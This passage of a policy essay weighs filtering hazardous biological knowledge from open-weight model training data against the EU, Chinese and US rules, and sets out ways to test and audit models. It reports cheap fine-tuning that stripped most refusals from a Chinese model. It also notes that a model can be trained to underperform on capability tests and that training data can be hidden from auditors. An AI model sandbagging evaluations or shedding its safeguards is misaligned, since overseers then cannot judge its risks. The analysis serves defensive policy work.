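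Shared filters mainly help developers that are willing to filter but lack biologists or time. A developer that refuses faces no penalty, and outsiders could not check whether a developer had used the common filter unless the filter came with tests or audits.

### Voluntary commitments and the European Union

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. The text gives examples of safeguards, including changing a model's behaviour and protecting unreleased weights, but doesn't mention filtering training data. Each company sets its own thresholds and largely judges its own compliance. The signatories included Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. The child-safety commitments that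 Thorn organised were far more specific about training data and were backed by criminal law.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists filtering and cleaning training data among its examples of appropriate safety measures, along with screening what users type and releasing a model in stages. Signatories can choose other measures, but under the code, safeguards should withstand attempts to remove them and suit the way the developer releases the model. Developers of open-weight models have few other safeguards that meet this standard, so the code gives them a stronger reason to filter than it gives companies that keep their weights private.

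The code requires signatories that develop the most capable general models to assess risks, including chemical and biological ones, and to report their assessments to the EU's AI Office. It helps developers comply with the AI Act, which also applies to those that don't sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, though that won't remove copies people have already downloaded.

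The law covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. A developer can try to avoid it by excluding Europe from its licence, as Tencent has done with several of its Hunyuan models. Such a licence matters to European businesses that might use the model, but it is unlikely to deter someone who plans to commit a serious crime with it.

### China's rules and the debate about open release

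Chinese regulators already require companies to screen training data, but mainly for reasons other than removing hazardous knowledge. A 2024 standard for public AI services tells companies to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, and to check samples of what they keep. Its list of 31 risks covers politics, discrimination, commercial law and personal rights, with no separate entry for biological weapons. The standard governs services offered to the public in China, so it may not cover a company that only publishes weights for people abroad.

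Another Chinese document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, comes much closer to a general filtering rule. Published in September 2024 by the national committee on cybersecurity standards, it says developers should exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This is clearer than anything in the EU code. But it is guidance, with no inspections or penalties for developers that ignore it. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai is also only advice.

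In 2026 the debate turned to whether China's strongest models should be open. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, describes researchers weighing the security risks of open-weight models against an innovation strategy that relies on them. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that Beijing might come to consider the most capable models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". The draft export controls of October also suggest a move towards restricting release where hacking is concerned.

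China also has strong reasons to keep publishing weights. Its State Council, the country's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence, according to a report by the Homeland Security Committee and another committee of the US House of Representatives. But the report also says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and that some developers have introduced licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

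Filtering would offer the Chinese government a compromise, because Chinese companies could keep publishing competitive models, as Moonshot did after removing security data from later training, while leaving out the subjects that worry officials most. Restricting open release altogether would protect more reliably, because nobody could download and retrain the strongest models, but it would give up the influence the State Council wants.

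### American measures against Chinese models

The House committees published their report on 20 November 2026. The announcement by one of them, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes an investigation into the origin of Chinese open-weight models, their training data and their use by American companies. The committees opened the investigation in April and used Airbnb (home rentals), DoorDash (delivery) and Anysphere (coding software) as examples.

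The committees' report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees want an American initiative to build open-weight models, a standard for documenting where models come from, and systematic testing of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of the report's headings for findings and recommendations mentions removing hazardous knowledge from training data.

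Yet the report contains good evidence for filtering. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the report's findings on Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which can build complete software attacks without help. Testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the share of harmful requests the model refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. That refusals can be removed so cheaply gives a developer reason to remove the hazardous knowledge instead.

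Banning Chinese models from government offices may protect those offices from insecure or manipulated software, but it doesn't stop a private person from downloading the same models. It also gives Chinese developers no reason to filter their models, since the ban applies whether or not they are filtered. A purchasing rule that required every supplier to filter, wherever it was based, would reward developers that did.

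An American open-weight initiative could make the pool of available models more or less dangerous. A strong unfiltered model would add another source of hazardous knowledge. But if the government paid for the model, it could make filtering a condition of funding and publish how well the filtered model competes.

Coverage of two other US bills also mentions no filtering requirement. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. An earlier bipartisan bill, covered in the Associated Press's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*, would ban Chinese AI from the federal government except for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.

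### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Filtering open-weight models generally would require Chinese developers to take part. At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, where the two governments could discuss filtering. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The joint commitments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't mention training data or open weights. David Sacks, an Asia specialist, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026) that the leaders made no progress on regulating AI development.

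Preparations for the next meeting were slightly more relevant to filtering. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

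After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent announced an agreement on another matter, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said the US lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs and a trade truce still to settle.

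An early agreement to filter therefore looks unlikely, but exchanging test methods could lead towards one. Both countries would suffer in a pandemic, and neither gains much from letting strangers download knowledge of how to start one. Each could keep unfiltered models for its own scientists, so it would give up little militarily.

That arrangement could itself cause suspicion. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton warns that rivalry over AI may lead each side to misread the other's intentions on biological weapons. A government that insists on filtering public models while keeping a complete virology model for itself might look as if it were preparing a weapon. The two sides would need to explain to each other who uses the complete models and for what.

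### Testing a released model

Any rule on filtering needs a way to check compliance. Open weights make part of this easy, because a tester in Washington can download a Chinese model and examine it without permission. Congress gave the US standards agency NIST $10 million in the 2026 financial year to evaluate China's leading models. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* (2026) also reports that a draft spending bill would require an initiative on foreign adversaries to develop ways to verify possible international agreements.

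The simplest test is a set of questions about the removed subject. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4.

A model that knows nothing scores 25% on average. On the roughly 865 questions left in the proxy benchmark after O'Brien and colleagues removed the guessable ones, luck can move that score by about 3 points in either direction, so the test can detect a model that knows about 4% or more of the answers. An inspector needs secret questions, because a developer can remove only the material that a public test covers. But with only 100 secret questions, the margin is about 8.5 points, and the inspector could miss a model that knows a tenth of the answers.

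A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. The model may refuse to answer, misunderstand the format or need more time to reason than the tester allowed. Its developer may have trained it to do badly on that kind of question. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out what a model can really do, and a low score may only show that they did it poorly. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by testing its worst-case version of gpt-oss.

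Extra training can help distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. If a small amount of training sharply improves the model's answers, including on facts the training text didn't cover, the knowledge was probably already in the model. If the answers improve slowly, and only on facts in the training text, the filter probably worked. The distinction is less clear for very capable models, which learn quickly and can infer some facts from others.

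High test scores are easier to interpret as evidence of danger, but they don't prove that a developer broke a promise to filter. The model may have inferred the answers from harmless text, or the filter may have missed some documents. Testing is therefore better suited to enforcing a rule about what a released model can do than a rule about what its developer must remove from the training data. Under either rule, a released model can't be withdrawn, so the important tests have to happen before release, with the developer's cooperation.

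### Auditing the training data

An auditor could instead inspect the training data. Searching it is feasible, since the *Deep Ignorance* filter cleared most of its documents with a keyword search that took little compute. It is harder to prove that the files the developer shows are the ones it trained on, because a company could present a dataset free of hazardous material and not disclose a second one.

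An auditor could check a developer's declared training data using copies of the model saved during training. The auditor would take one copy, repeat the next stretch of training on the declared data, and check whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. Repeating 1% of the training of gpt-oss-120b would take about 21,000 H100 hours, or $84,000 at $4 an hour. But if the developer had used all its undeclared data in one short stretch, a random 1% sample would have about a 1% chance of including it. A larger sample would cost more, and the auditor would also need the developer's code and similar equipment.

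Companies that already keep their training data secret would probably resist such audits. Chinese and American companies are unlikely to open their training records to inspectors from the other country. A neutral laboratory could keep the records confidential, but both governments would have to trust it. Tests on models require much less trust, so an international agreement would probably rely on them first.

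### Objections to general filtering

A general filter would give whoever controls it great influence over what models are trained on. Users can choose another model if one company removes too much, but a mistake in a list that every developer uses affects every developer's models. Officials could also add subjects to the list that are merely embarrassing or politically unwelcome. This worry is realistic, because China's rules already combine ordinary safety concerns with political control over training data. Keeping the list confidential makes abuse harder to detect, because scientists can't see the list to challenge it.

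Bloomfield and colleagues try to limit this power by giving decisions to an independent board, with published rules, deadlines and a right of appeal. They point to the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data, which lack such protections. These committees can take months to answer a request, scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and appeals are difficult or impossible. A body that manages a shared text filter would need similar limits, but it could publish the general subjects the filter covers without publishing the documents.

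Biologists would also lose some of the benefits of better models. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes dropping large swaths of data from training as the main option for exclusion, and notes that the most competitive AI uses all the data available. A virologist can now switch models if one lacks the knowledge they need. General filtering would remove that option for both virologists and misusers. It would therefore need a reliable way for scientists, including those in poorer countries and small laboratories, to use unfiltered models.

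Experts also disagree about what counts as hazardous. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because people interpret the phrase differently, but their own data levels use the same words. They call the levels preliminary and want the board to replace the general descriptions with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Defining hazards this specifically in textbooks and research papers would be even harder.

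General filtering would not affect the unfiltered models already in circulation, and their owners can make them more useful by connecting them to better search tools and software. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore treats screening training data as one of several measures, along with tests before release, access controls and monitoring during use.

### How many developers have to take part

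Because misusers can switch to an unfiltered model, it matters more which developers don't filter than how many do. Suppose six developers publish open-weight models, and five of them are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 months behind the leader. If the leader filters and these lags stay constant, the time until an unfiltered model matches the leader's current one is the lag of the closest developer that doesn't filter.

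| Developers that filter | Number taking part | Time until an unfiltered model catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 1 of 6 | 1 month |
| Everyone except the second | 5 of 6 | 1 month |
| The first three | 3 of 6 | 3 months |
| The first four | 4 of 6 | 6 months |
| Everyone except the last | 5 of 6 | 12 months |

An agreement that covers five of the six developers can therefore delay access to the hazardous knowledge by a year or by only a month. With full coverage, the delay would last until a new developer caught up or someone restored the missing knowledge to a filtered model and published it. A developer that keeps its weights private doesn't count as a holdout, since nobody can download its model.

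On this measure, China's choices matter more than those of the EU or the United States. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the House committees had reviewed, behind six Chinese models. A rule that bound every American and European developer would leave most of the leading open models unfiltered. If China required its companies either to filter their models or to keep their strongest weights private, that rule would cover most of the leading open models, and Western rules could cover much of the rest.

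Even a successful agreement would need to expand over time, because training a model of any given strength becomes cheaper each year and more organisations would be able to supply the knowledge that was filtered out. Many universities and small companies can already build biological models, so agreements among developers are unlikely to cover them all, but the newest laboratory data comes from fewer places. Few organisations can train a leading large language model, but the text that makes it hazardous is already on the web, so controls have to apply to developers rather than to the data.
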